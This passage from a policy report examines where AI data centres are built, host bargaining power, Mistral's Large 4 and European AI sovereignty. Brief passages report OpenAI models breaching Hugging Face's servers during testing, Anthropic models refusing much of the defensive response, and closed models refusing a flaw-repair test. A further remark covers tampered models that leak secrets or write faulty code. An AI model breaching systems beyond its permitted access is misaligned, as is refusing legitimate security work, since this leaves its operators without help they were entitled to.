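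The Nordic countries also have an advantage in emissions. In the same model, the small cluster would emit 412 tonnes of carbon dioxide a year on Sweden's grid and 9,624 on the UAE's. On those grids, the gigawatt site would emit about 170,000 tonnes and 3.9 million tonnes. The Swedish figures somewhat understate the added emissions, because electricity that a data centre uses in Sweden can't be exported, and a neighbouring country may burn gas or coal to replace it.

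### Trinidad and Tobago

In July 2026 Trinidad and Tobago signed agreements with American technology companies to let them build data centres there, the first deal of its kind in the Caribbean. GZERO Media (2026) reports a promise of over 5,000 jobs in a country of 1.5 million people. At the African project's ratio of about three jobs per megawatt, that many permanent jobs would require about 1.6 gigawatts of capacity, so the total probably includes construction workers.

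Critics asked whether the country could spare the electricity and water. Its power stations run almost entirely on natural gas, which the country can also export or turn into ammonia and methanol. A gigawatt site would use 8.4 TWh a year, close to the country's entire current electricity use. Power stations that turn 45 per cent of the gas's energy into electricity would burn about 64 trillion British thermal units (BTU) of gas to supply it. At about $6.60 per million BTU, that gas would be worth $420 million, as much as the site would pay for its electricity. If exporters could earn more than that after shipping and processing, the country would do better to sell the gas.

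The comparison is better for the host if developers bring new power plants and pay a price that reflects the value of the fuel. For a small state, the terms of the electricity contract may matter more than the number of jobs announced.

### Trump's threat to tax companies that build abroad

Google's Finnish investment also met opposition from the company's home government. On 14 September 2026, five days after the announcement, President Trump wrote on social media that Google was going to Finland only because it found American permits too difficult. He was unhappy and wanted the company to change its mind (STT, *Trump*, 2026). Orpo answered the next day that he was not very worried. He saw no possibility that Google would withdraw, because it had large contracts and commitments in Finland (Suopanki, *Pääministeri Orpo ei usko Googlen vetäytyvän Suomen-investoinneista Trumpin vuoksi*, 2026).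 He read the remark as a message to Americans about their own investment climate.

Trump went further at a press conference on 20 November, saying that American companies that built data centres in other countries would face "a tremendous tax". He also mentioned a project in Finland and said his administration would not let it proceed (Mollman, 2026, *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas*). He did not name the company, but Google is the obvious candidate. He also said that companies "can" build abroad if they pay, so it was unclear whether he meant a ban or a charge.

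His stated reason was that China would otherwise "take all of them", according to Associated Press' *US tech companies that build AI data centers in other countries* (2026). This is hard to reconcile with his administration's other policies. It has a programme to promote American AI infrastructure abroad, it supported the campus in Abu Dhabi, and four days before the press conference it had exempted American companies from part of its new chip rule for Southeast Asia. Reuters' *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026) notes that Equinix and Digital Realty, two large American operators, already run many sites overseas, often to be near customers. A broad tax would affect ordinary cloud and payment services as well as AI.

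Trump said he had not yet told his officials about the plan. *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad* (Stan, 2026) found that the White House repeated the remarks in its summary of the briefing but set out no policy in that day's releases. No order or bill to carry out the threat had appeared by early December. A new tax would normally need an act of Congress, but the government could make foreign sites harder to build by requiring licences for their chips.

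Even a moderate tax could outweigh the savings from cheaper Nordic electricity. A 10 per cent charge on the gigawatt site would cost $3.8 billion. Cutting the electricity price from $50 to $30 saves the operator $168 million a year, so the savings would take more than 22 years to cover the tax. But avoiding a long delay could be worth more than the tax. In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, a one-year delay to a 100-megawatt site cost $543 million, which would be about $5.4 billion for a site ten times the size. If American permits would delay Google by a year or more, as Trump's complaint implies, it might pay the tax and build in Finland.

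The US government can also compete by making it easier to build at home. On 19 November the Senate passed a bill that would speed up permits for power plants and transmission lines and make data centres pay for the energy and grid upgrades they require. The bill still had to pass the House. Trump praised it and urged American communities to demand more from developers. He said that builders in Louisiana were paying teachers $50,000 to get a project approved and that residents elsewhere were getting $10,000 each, but he did not name the companies or the exact places. By comparison, Google's €31 million for its four Finnish communities works out at about €460 per resident, spread over four years.

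## France and the European Union: training at home as a fallback

Mistral, a Paris company, designs its own models and trains them on its own chips. For these models, France is both the host country and the developer's home state, which were different countries in most of the earlier cases. A US order like the one of June 2026 would not bind Mistral, although US law can restrict the chips the company buys.

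A single site can serve both a domestic and a foreign developer. In May 2025 the Emirati investor MGX, the French public bank Bpifrance, Mistral and Nvidia announced a campus near Paris with a planned capacity of 1.4 gigawatts. Any part Mistral used would help France keep a model of its own, but if a foreign developer rented the rest, France would gain from that part only what other host countries gain.

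### Mistral's money and chips

Arthur Mensch, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Mistral in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. Most of its funding is private. In September 2025 ASML, the Dutch company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines, put €1.3 billion into a €1.7 billion funding round. Earlier investors include Bpifrance, Nvidia and several American venture-capital firms. These investments don't change which state's law binds Mistral, but a sale of the company to an American one could.

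Mistral's largest model, Large 4, has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active at each step. Mistral trained it from scratch on 3,800 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips in its own European data centres. Pierre Stock, the company's vice president of science, described the chips as a 10-megawatt cluster in France, according to *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026). Training took about two months, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026).

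If each chip does the work of 2.5 H100s, the cluster equals about 9,500 H100s, or 1 per cent of the Abilene site in Texas. At 40 per cent of full speed for 60 days, it would have performed

9,500 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 5.2 million seconds ≈ 2 × 10²⁵ operations,

a fifth of the threshold in the rescinded US rule. That is probably an upper estimate. With 49 billion active parameters, it would imply 67 trillion items of training data, and Alibaba used about 36 trillion for its Qwen3 models in 2025.

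The run was cheap by frontier standards. It took 5.5 million chip-hours, which would cost $22 million at an assumed rent of $4 per chip-hour. That figure excludes staff, failed experiments and the later stages of training. Mistral trained its previous flagship, Large 3, on 3,000 H200s, which compute about as fast as H100s. Its training cluster therefore roughly tripled in under a year.

### How Large 4 compares

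Mistral released Large 4's weights on 29 October 2026, after three more weeks of training on graded tasks. Mistral calls it the best open-weight model for coding. The table compares it with leading closed and Chinese models. The overall scores come from the Intelligence Index, which combines nine tests and is produced by the AI testing company Artificial Analysis (2026). FrontierCode measures whether a project's maintainer would accept a model's changes to real software, and Terminal-Bench tests whether a model can complete tasks through a computer's command line.

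| Model | Weights at the end of October 2026 | Intelligence Index | FrontierCode 2.0 | Terminal-Bench 4.0 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (US) | Closed | 58 | 46% | Not given |
| GPT-6 Astra (US) | Closed | 57 | 42% | Not given |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro (China) | Promised | 46 | Not given | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (China) | Open | 32 | 28% | 31% |
| GLM-5.3 (China) | Open | 32 | 18% | 40% |
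| Mistral Large 4 (France) | Open | 26 | 20% | 41% |

Large 4's overall score comes from a slightly later version of the index, cited in *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026). Maier calls the model mid-pack, but also the strongest open-weight model from outside China.

Mistral's claim to lead in coding depends on whose results one uses. In Mistral's FrontierCode chart, DeepSeek's model scores 19.3 per cent, just below Large 4, but Artificial Analysis measured DeepSeek's model at 28 per cent with its own testing software. The chart also leaves out Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot had not yet released.

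The tests also give different estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured how long open-weight models took to reach earlier frontier scores. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo was 177. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the average gap at about four months. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an Epoch AI analysis by Barry, found a longer delay in cybersecurity for GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on its measure.

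These estimates may be too favorable to open-weight models. When Artificial Analysis changed its tests in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leading model grew from 3 points to 12. The new index relies mainly on questions or answers that developers cannot see, so it is harder to train a model to score well on it.

Large 4 is much more useful for some kinds of work than others. In Raschka's breakdown, it scores 40.6 for knowledge work, such as office tasks, but only 13.0 for science. Surge AI's *DAYJOB* page gives it 13.9 per cent on 60 tasks that test engineering judgement in unfamiliar software, against 50.6 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5.5. But Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored only 16.1 per cent, so some closed models have this weakness too.

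Stock also called Large 4 the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but it ranks third in Mistral's own chart, at 51 per cent, behind models from DeepSeek (57 per cent) and Xiaomi (56 per cent). Large 4 did get the highest score of any model, 82 per cent, on a test in which a model must reproduce a software flaw and then repair it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero on that test because they refused the task.

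In an emergency, a model's refusals can matter as much as its ability. In July 2026, OpenAI models breached the servers of the AI company Hugging Face during testing. Hugging Face's staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, but those models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, Nolan reports. Hugging Face needed a fallback even though the US government had not cut off its access to American models.

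### The cost of catching up

Woodward and Rogoyski summarise Epoch AI's estimates that the cost of hardware and energy for a frontier model's final training run has grown by a factor of about 2.4 a year since 2016 and 3.5 a year since 2020. They also cite estimates that put the whole training programme at hundreds of millions of dollars for a 2026 frontier model and $1 billion to $3 billion for a late-2027 model.

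If a programme costs $500 million in 2026 and costs grow at the slower rate, its successors would cost $1.2 billion in 2027 and $2.9 billion in 2028. At the faster rate, the 2028 figure would be $6.1 billion. Both rates are based on past years, and shortages of power, capital and data may slow future growth.

Better methods halve the computation needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A model that cost $500 million in computing would cost about $63 million two years later, even if chips did not improve. These improvements let Mistral train a useful model on 3,800 chips. But a country that builds last year's model does not catch up, because the leaders use the same improvements on much larger clusters.

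### The EU's planned gigafactories

The European Union wants four or five "AI gigafactories", each with about 100,000 advanced chips and run by a European-led group of companies. They are part of InvestAI, a programme that aims to raise €200 billion. In June 2025 the European Commission reported 76 expressions of interest, covering 60 sites in 16 member states. In the second half of 2026, Woodward and Rogoyski still treated the gigafactories as plans.

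*Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, projects five of them by 2027 and says the EU has committed over €20 billion to AI computing. The 2027 date looks too early for any site that still lacked approval at the end of 2026. Such a site would not open until late 2028, even if it took only the 22 to 24 months that Carnegie's researchers modelled for the fastest countries.

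The next table shows each cluster's size in H100-equivalents, assuming that each chip in the gigafactories and in Colossus 2, SpaceX's largest site, is equivalent to 2.5 H100s.

| Cluster | Status | H100-equivalents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mistral's cluster for Large 4 | Running | 9,500 |
| Jupiter, a public German supercomputer | Running | 24,000 |
| One gigafactory | Planned | 250,000 |
| New Carlisle, used by Anthropic | Running | 818,000 |
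| Abilene, used by OpenAI | Running | 1 million |
| All five gigafactories | Planned | 1.25 million |
| Colossus 2 (550,000 chips) | Running | 1.4 million |

The five gigafactories together would therefore have less computing power than Colossus 2 already has. They would also be in different places, which makes it hard to use them for one training run. Newer chips would raise the European total, but SpaceX plans to expand its site to a million chips.

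Money is another obstacle. If the whole €20 billion were split evenly among five sites, each would get about $4.6 billion. Epoch AI estimates that the first two buildings in Abu Dhabi, which have about the same computing power as one gigafactory, cost $7.6 billion. Industrial electricity also costs about twice as much in Europe as in the United States, according to Woodward and Rogoyski.

A gigafactory would still provide far more computing power than Mistral has. In two months, it could do 26 times the computation used to train Large 4. Even Jupiter could match Large 4's training run in under a month if its many research users gave up the whole machine. To train a model of that size, Europe needs a team able to use the chips, and an owner willing to give that team priority, more than it needs additional chips.

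The OECD post argues that countries could train frontier models by pooling resources. It compares training to writing a book and inference to printing copies. Countries could share the large fixed cost of training, and each could then run the model at home. As evidence of available talent, the post says that 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers come from or work in countries other than the United States and China. That count includes a French researcher who works for OpenAI, so it shows only whom a European project might attract.

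European ownership would not end dependence on American chips. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the Center for a New American Security's *Sovereign AI Index* (April 2026) found that about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and that four-fifths of those, or 56 per cent of all the projects it tracked, had an American one. The index concluded that countries which build data centres to escape American clouds mostly move their dependence to another layer of the technology stack. Its 50 top-ranked models all came from the United States or China, so none of Mistral's made the list.

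### Imports, national models and reserves

The debate is over how much a country should spend on a model weaker than the leading American ones, and what it should rely on for everyday use. Hardly anyone involved expects France or Germany to match the American leaders soon.

In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht argues that middle powers should put imports first. He describes three levels of danger: a supplier may raise prices, it may ration computing when capacity is short, or its government may cut customers off altogether. Competition among suppliers limits the price risk, and running inference in several places, such as Norway, the Gulf and local data centres, helps protect against rationing. In case of a cut-off, he recommends secure national facilities for defence work and a weaker model held by close allies, with Mistral as a possible joint fallback for Europe.

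Leicht mainly worries that national developers will fail slowly. A government that has invested hundreds of millions of dollars will be tempted to wait another year and put off negotiating for better models. It may also force its own offices to use the domestic product. Mistral's Large 4 scores 26 on the Intelligence Index and Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58, so requiring French companies to use Mistral could do them real harm. Leicht accepts limited support for national developers if it does not displace imports.

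He also doubts that the business can last, because the leaders earn most of the revenue while the cost of following them keeps rising. Mistral argues that customers will pay for continuity, which Stock says is the top request from clients in finance, manufacturing and healthcare. Stock has an interest in saying so, but the June shutdown gave those clients a good reason to ask for it.

A former member of the British government's Foundation Model Taskforce makes the opposite case in *Against Comparative Advantage*. The taskforce had decided that a British model was a poor use of public money, and the post sets out the best argument for a different answer:

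1. Countries need frontier AI where small differences in ability decide the outcome, as in defence and some markets.
2. American access is uncertain, because safety concerns, fear of copying and foreign policy all push towards restriction. The US Treasury secretary reportedly used a visit to Japan to tell its government that selected banks would get Mythos.
3. Open-weight models are uncertain too. Developers may stop giving away models that cost billions, and Alibaba had kept its two latest Qwen models closed. Chinese models may also contain hidden behaviour that testers cannot reliably find.
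4. A country should therefore keep seeking American models, but also fund a laboratory whose own models remain available if access fails.

The post compares this with South Korea's steel industry. In 1969 the World Bank advised against a Korean steel mill, and by 1981 it called the company that built it the world's most efficient steel producer. The comparison supports a bolder claim than the post makes, because the Korean company overtook its rivals while the proposed laboratories would only provide a fallback. Steel also stayed useful while the company learned to make it, whereas an AI model goes out of date within months.

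The proposed laboratories are supposed to advance open-weight models. Europe's strongest developer does not yet do so overall, because free Chinese models score higher. The reasons to pay for a European model are therefore trust and having a developer at home that can build the next one.

Woodward and Rogoyski think most states have better uses for their money than frontier training. They recommend access guarantees, domestic inference, stored open-weight models and computing shared between neighbours. They also say important users should have two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries, and should regularly practise switching to a local model. They estimate that domestic inference would cost tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars, and a national version of an existing open-weight model under $10 million.

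They compare this to satellite navigation. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, so Europe built its own system, Galileo, despite the alliance. Galileo is a limited precedent for AI, because a navigation satellite stays useful for many years without matching a rival's newest one.

### If American models stopped for a year

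Suppose Washington barred foreigners from all closed American models for a year but left the chips already in Europe alone. This would be far broader than the June order. The table shows what each source of supply would keep running.

| Source of supply | On the first day | Quality at the start | After a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Contracts with several American developers | Nothing | None | Nothing until Washington relents |
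| Stored Chinese open-weight models | As much as local chips can serve | Three to seven months behind on recent estimates | 15 to 19 months behind, without new releases |
| Mistral's models | As much as local chips can serve | Below the best Chinese models overall | New versions, if Mistral keeps its staff and chips |

Leicht recommends diverse imports, which would protect a country against high prices or a failure at one company. But if Washington cut off access, all of those imports would fail at once, and only the fallback in his plan would work. Woodward and Rogoyski advise negotiating a guarantee with Washington. This might prevent the cut-off or exempt hospitals, but it could not keep any systems running if Washington broke it.

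Any organisation that had prepared could use stored weights at once. The model would not get worse during the year, so a bank could keep using it to sort documents. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judged in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 could already do many of the coding and agent tasks for which customers pay Anthropic. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise think that much defensive security work, such as reviewing code and deciding which flaws to repair first, does not need a frontier model.

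The loss would be greatest where an opponent has the newer model. British and American testers found Kimi K3 well behind the leading closed models at cyberattacks, and a defender who kept using it would face attackers whose tools kept improving. In software or finance, European companies would compete for a year against American companies that had better models.

A national developer could keep training, so its advantage would grow with time. But Mistral served the public preview of Large 4 on the same infrastructure it had used to train the model. If much of Europe switched to Mistral in a week, the company would have to choose between serving new customers and training its next model, because doing both would take far more than 3,800 chips. Leicht also writes that such developers learn partly by distillation from the leaders' models, which would be harder if those models were unavailable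 in Europe.

A ban on new American chips would be worse for every option, and would make a stock of chips more useful than a choice of models. Existing chips might last about five years, so services could continue for some time, but Mistral could not build a larger cluster.

### What open-weight models still depend on

Open-weight models are the best evidence that a country can have usable access without training anything. A Finnish ministry can download Mistral's Large 4 as easily as a French one can. France's advantage in having Mistral is some say over the company's next model, through the law, public contracts and investment.

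Eighteen H100s can hold a copy of Kimi K3, but Moonshot recommends running it on systems of at least 64 chips. At the cost Epoch AI gives for Abu Dhabi, $100 million would pay for about 1,300 of Nvidia's GB300 chips and their share of the building, enough for about 20 such systems. These systems could support important public services, but not a national economy.

Many organisations will rent the chips instead, often from American companies. An American cloud company serving a Chinese model in Frankfurt would have to stop if the US government ordered it to. According to Mozilla, the US government considered banning open-weight models in the summer of 2026 but decided against it. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore advise governments to keep their own copies of the model files and the chips to run them. Large 4 is free to use, but Maier notes that its licence requires companies to get Mistral's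 permission before offering it as a service. A government's cloud supplier should therefore get that permission in advance.

A state also needs people who can test a model, adapt it and keep it running. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of evaluation and skills at tens of millions of dollars a year. These people would also have to deal with models that may not be trustworthy. Stock warns that someone could alter a Chinese model so that it leaks a company's secrets. Running the model on a network with no outside connection would largely prevent leaks, but it would not stop the model from writing subtly faulty code. Buyers would worry less about a European model if they trusted its developer, but they would still have to test it.

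Europe's access to future Chinese models is less certain than its access to those it has already downloaded. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and offers simplified licensing for open-source exports.

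The exemption protects a European user of Kimi K3, whose weights have been public since July. Beijing could still use a licence requirement, even a simplified one, to delay or block the export of a later model. ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) adds that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until a final list takes effect. A complete halt to exports seems unlikely, because the commerce ministry says most AI technology will stay freely exportable and China gains influence when foreigners build on its models. If Beijing did keep its best new models at home while Washington withheld American models, Europe would depend on Mistral for new ones, and Mistral would still need American chips to train them.

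## When a host has bargaining power, and who has more

To get more than rent and taxes from a developer, a host country must be able to threaten a loss that the developer cannot easily avoid. The best-known theory of when a host can do this comes from the economist Raymond Vernon's work on multinational companies. It applies fairly well to a data centre's buildings and power connections, but not to the chips or the models.

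### Vernon's obsolescing bargain

Vernon described the "obsolescing bargain" in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), which presented the main results of a Harvard project on large American multinationals. Eden (2000), in *The realist adjusts the sails*, explains that Vernon thought friction between multinationals and governments was inevitable because multinationals answer to shareholders and operate worldwide, while governments answer to citizens and have power only inside their borders.

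Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004), in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*, set out the theory in general terms. For a copper mine, it works like this:

1. Before it invests, the company can choose among several countries, and the host lacks the capital and skill to dig the mine itself. The host therefore offers generous terms.
2. The company spends its money on a mine that it can't move.
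3. If the mine earns more than either side expected and the profits go abroad, the terms begin to look too generous. Meanwhile, local people learn how to run a mine.
4. The government demands higher taxes or part ownership, or takes the mine.

Both sides can still be better off than without the mine. What changes over time is how they divide the gain.

The wave of nationalisations in the early 1970s seemed to confirm the theory, but even then some companies protected themselves. When Chile nationalised its copper industry in 1971, the American company Anaconda, which had no local allies, got no compensation. Its rival Kennecott had built alliances in Chile and abroad, and it recovered nearly the full value of its investment.

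Factories gave hosts less power than mines did. Kobrin's *Testing the bargaining hypothesis in the manufacturing sector in developing countries* (1987), which used data on 563 subsidiaries of American manufacturers in 49 countries, found that relative bargaining power explained the outcomes but did not shift steadily towards the hosts as it had in mining. A study of foreign car makers in Mexico found that power shifted from the government to the companies. The government was strongest when the companies wanted to enter the Mexican market, and it weakened once they had local suppliers and dealers who depended on them.

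Companies can also call on their home government. In the 1980s, foreign oil companies defeated Canada's National Energy Program by moving their rigs out of the country, cancelling investments and getting the US government to intervene. Eden and colleagues conclude that bargains seldom obsolesce in practice. They propose treating Vernon's theory as a special case of repeated bargaining, in which the result depends on each side's goals, resources and constraints.

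### Whether a data centre is more like a mine or a factory

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey and colleagues, 2026) compares AI with twentieth-century oil concessions and notes that oil companies had to go where the oil was, whereas companies present AI as something any country can grow.

Once a developer has built a site, however, leaving is expensive. Of the $38 billion cost of the gigawatt site in the earlier example, $10 billion went on buildings, cooling and electrical equipment. If these last 20 years and capital costs 7 per cent a year, replacing them elsewhere would cost about $940 million a year. In theory, the host could raise its annual charges by up to that amount before moving the chips to a new building would save the operator money. Spread over the 8.4 terawatt-hours of electricity the site uses a year, that is an extra $112 per megawatt-hour, which would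 more than triple the price. The host's annual income would rise from about $0.6 billion to $1.5 billion.

A shortage of good sites also strengthens a host's bargaining position. Replacing a site takes about two years even in the fastest countries, and opposition to data centres is growing in the United States. Brookings reports that bills for statewide moratoriums are advancing in some states with bipartisan support, that some counties already have moratoriums, and that some governors want new taxes on data centres' energy use. But it also ranks the United States among the fastest countries at getting power to a new site.

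The chips, which make up most of the investment, weaken the host's bargaining power. The next table assumes that $28 billion of chips and servers lose their value evenly over five years, and the buildings over 20.

| Time | Chips and servers | Buildings and equipment | Total the owner could lose |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Opening | $28.0 billion | $10.0 billion | $38.0 billion |
| After three years | $11.2 billion | $8.5 billion | $19.7 billion |
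| After five years, before new chips | $0 | $7.5 billion | $7.5 billion |
| After five years, with new chips | $28.0 billion | $7.5 billion | $35.5 billion |

Old chips would still earn some rent, so the fall is smaller than the table suggests. But a mine can produce for decades after the company has paid for it, while a data centre needs another very large investment every few years. The host's bargaining power over the owner is strongest just after a delivery of chips and weakest just before the next one, when the owner can choose among countries again. A host that has abused its position may not get the new chips.

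The operator also keeps control of much of what happens inside the building. It can lock accounts, delete encryption keys and stop its software, all from another country. A developer can copy a finished model out in minutes, as calculated earlier. A government that seized the site might find working chips, but it would need its own engineers to run them and other suppliers to repair them.

### Hosts that changed the terms

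Hosts have raised charges on data centres after companies built them. Malaysia's electricity tariff of July 2025 and Finland's decision to remove a tax reduction both affected existing sites. Sweden did the same in July 2023, when it abolished the reduced electricity tax it had given data centres since 2017. Even so, Meta kept its site at Luleå, and Microsoft announced another $3.2 billion of investment in Sweden in 2024.

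These cases support a modest version of Vernon's theory. Each government obtained money through general rules on tax or electricity, without threatening to shut anyone down. None used the change to ask for models or guaranteed computing time. The pauses on new grid connections in places like Singapore and Denmark did not increase the host's power over existing owners, and may have helped those owners by keeping out competitors.

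Legal demands have met more resistance. In early 2025 the British government secretly ordered Apple to provide access to encrypted cloud backups. Apple withdrew its strongest encryption option from British users, and American officials objected to the order. That August the US director of national intelligence said Britain had agreed to drop the demand, but later press reports described a narrower order covering only British users. Britain's power came from Apple's many customers there, not from data centres, but the dispute shows how quickly a company's home government can become involved.

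The Netherlands provoked a harsher response in September 2025, when it took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chip maker based in Nijmegen. China blocked exports from the Chinese plant that finishes most of Nexperia's chips, and car makers abroad began to run short of them. The Dutch government suspended its order in November. The government had legal power over the company's headquarters, but China controlled a later stage of production.

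A country that took over an American data centre would face a similar problem, since the United States can stop further chip deliveries. It has also shown that it can decide which tenants a foreign site may serve, and President Trump has threatened to tax companies for building abroad. Vernon mainly considered the host and the investor, but in AI the investor's home state may have more bargaining power than either.

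### What a 90-day cut-off would cost

Suppose a host cut off a site as large as the finished Stargate UAE, for which Epoch AI projects 2.021 million H100-equivalents. At an assumed $2 per H100-equivalent per hour, 90 days of its computing would be worth

2,021,000 × 24 × 90 × $2 ≈ $8.7 billion.

The price matters a great deal, and $2 is probably high for such new chips, because an hour of H100-equivalent work costs less on them than on an actual H100. The next table also uses the $4 rent assumed earlier for one of Mistral's Grace Blackwell chips, which does the work of about 2.5 H100s. The lowest price is the site's own cost, which spreads the $37.9 billion over five years and adds electricity and a yearly profit of 10 per cent of the capital.

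| Basis for the price | Price per H100-equivalent hour | Value of 90 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cost of the site plus profit | $0.67 | $2.9 billion |
| Newer chips at $4 each per hour | $1.60 | $7.0 billion |
| Original assumption | $2.00 | $8.7 billion |
| Emergency purchase during a shortage | $3.00 | $13.1 billion |

The harm to the developer also depends on how much of its computing is at that site. For example, the developer might be able to move its most urgent work to 10 per cent of its computing elsewhere by delaying less urgent experiments that normally run there.

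| Site's share of the developer's computing | Computing lost after moving work | Loss as a share of the total | Value at $2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | None | 0% | $0 |
| 10% | 0.2 million H100-equivalents | 1% | $0.9 billion |
| 20% | 1.2 million | 12% | $5.2 billion |
| 50% | 1.8 million | 45% | $7.9 billion |

The calculation treats postponed experiments as costless, so it understates the developer's losses, but it still shows why a second and third site are so valuable. A developer with 10 per cent more computing than it needs can absorb the loss of any site that provides up to 9 per cent of its total. If it lost a site that provides 50 per cent, customers would lose service and the next model would be late, and the rental price of chips does not capture those losses.

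A host that only supplies land and power, earning $606 million a year, would lose only about $150 million over the same 90 days. The greater risk is that the operator never comes back. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, losing $606 million every year is equivalent to losing $8.7 billion today, which happens to match the developer's loss over 90 days at $2. If other customers would buy most of the electricity, the host's permanent loss falls to about $3.9 billion.

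The UAE has more to lose, because G42 probably owns the chips. If OpenAI pays only for the computing it receives, a cut-off would end those payments, and G42 would lose up to $8.7 billion in rent at the $2 price. OpenAI would lose whatever the computing was worth to it beyond the rent. If the contract included damages for interruption, G42 would lose even more.

Washington could then hold back new chips. The planned 500,000 chips a year equal about 1.25 million H100s, and each chip would work for about five years. A one-year halt would therefore cost sites in the UAE

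1.25 million × 5 years = 6.25 million H100-years

of computing. The host would have withheld only 0.5 million H100-years from OpenAI. Most of the planned chips are for American operators, who would suffer too, but they could install them elsewhere.

A host can usually carry out such a threat only once. Afterwards, the developer has a reason to pay for spare capacity it had thought unnecessary, and it can build a replacement within about two years. Other developers will ask for lower prices or avoid the country. A host that never carries out its threat keeps these customers, but they may stop believing the threat. Governments have instead raised taxes by small amounts, perhaps because this avoids the dilemma.

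### The argument that hosts could gain leverage over Washington

Despite these figures, Brookings worries that if much of the American AI industry came to depend on foreign sites, host states could acquire "structural leverage over U.S. technological and economic decisions" and use it during a diplomatic dispute. It compares the danger to dependence on Taiwan's chip factories. It does not expect AI sites to become as concentrated, but it thinks clusters that are slow to replace could lead the United States to promise to defend more countries.

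Scale is the weak point of the argument today. The large data centres on Epoch AI's list total 15.7 gigawatts. Stargate UAE's full gigawatt, if added, would provide 6 per cent of the new total. All 5 gigawatts of the Abu Dhabi campus would provide 24 per cent, a serious dependence. But the rest of the campus has no completion date, and other sites will grow in the meantime. If they reached 60 gigawatts first, the campus would provide less than 8 per cent.

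Iran's attacks on Amazon's Gulf sites in March 2026 were a rough test of how well a large company copes with losing foreign sites. Customers in the Gulf suffered for months, but Amazon had enough capacity elsewhere to launch Fable 5 in many other regions that June. A developer that lost its main training cluster would be much worse off.

Brookings names no host that has used this kind of leverage. Its paper sets out questions for a longer project and does not estimate how likely the danger is. It says the risk depends on who operates the site, what work is done there and how closely the host's interests match Washington's.

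The comparison with Taiwan suggests that a host could have influence without ever threatening to turn off the power, because American officials might hesitate to offend it or leave it undefended. In the UAE, this would be hard to distinguish from influence the country already has, since American troops were stationed there long before the campus. Brookings is right to raise the issue before the sites are built, when Washington can most easily limit its dependence.

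### Chokepoints

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, offers a better account of who has power in a supply chain. They argue that global networks often depend on a few central points, and that a state with authority over one of them can use it against others. It can watch what passes through (the "panopticon effect") or cut others off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their examples include SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments. The United States used SWIFT data to trace terrorist finance, and American and European pressure led SWIFT to exclude Iranian banks.

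A state that is important to a network has bargaining power only if it has legal authority over the companies at the central point, it has institutions that can direct them, and users lack a good way around that point. A country that hosts ordinary data centres has authority over the sites, but users can usually go elsewhere. Some suppliers come closer to meeting all three conditions.

| Country | What it could withhold | How easily buyers could replace it | What limits its power |
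| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Host of one gigawatt site | Power and access to the machines | At once with spare capacity, otherwise about two years | Lost income and new chips |
| South Korea | Most of the memory used in AI chips | Slowly, with the whole industry short of supply | American equipment and military protection |
| Taiwan | Manufacture of Nvidia's best chips | Over several years | Its need for American protection |
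| Netherlands | Machines that print the most advanced chips | No other maker exists | American parts, and machines already sold keep working |
| United States | Chip licences and closed models | With weaker Chinese products | Lost sales and allies' trust |

A country can use a strong chokepoint more than once without losing it. China reportedly held back rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics, from Japan in 2010. Japan found other suppliers for part of its needs, but China still dominated refining in 2025. That October, China announced much wider export controls. Within weeks, the United States agreed to a one-year suspension of a rule that extended its own export restrictions to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies, and China suspended its newest controls in return. No host of AI data centres has obtained a comparable concession by threatening to withhold computing.

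A government that hosts a monopoly supplier cannot always follow its own policy. Chatham House describes the Dutch company ASML, the only supplier of extreme ultraviolet machines for printing chips, as a bargaining chip for the Netherlands. But under American pressure, the Dutch government has kept ASML from selling those machines to China since 2019. The machines use a light source made in California, which gave Washington leverage too.

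### South Korea's memory makers

South Korea has the clearest advantage as a supplier among countries without a leading AI developer. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), memory chips stacked next to the processor so that it can read a model's weights quickly. Two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK hynix, have 83 per cent of the HBM market, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Sam Altman a Samsung vezetőivel tárgyalt* (2026). Micron, an American company, supplies most of the rest and warns that the memory shortage could last until 2028.

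A halt in Korean supply would affect every developer. Suppose chip makers add 10 million H100-equivalents a year and cannot replace the Korean share from stock. A 90-day halt would then prevent or delay

10 million × 0.83 × 90 ÷ 365 ≈ 2 million H100-equivalents,

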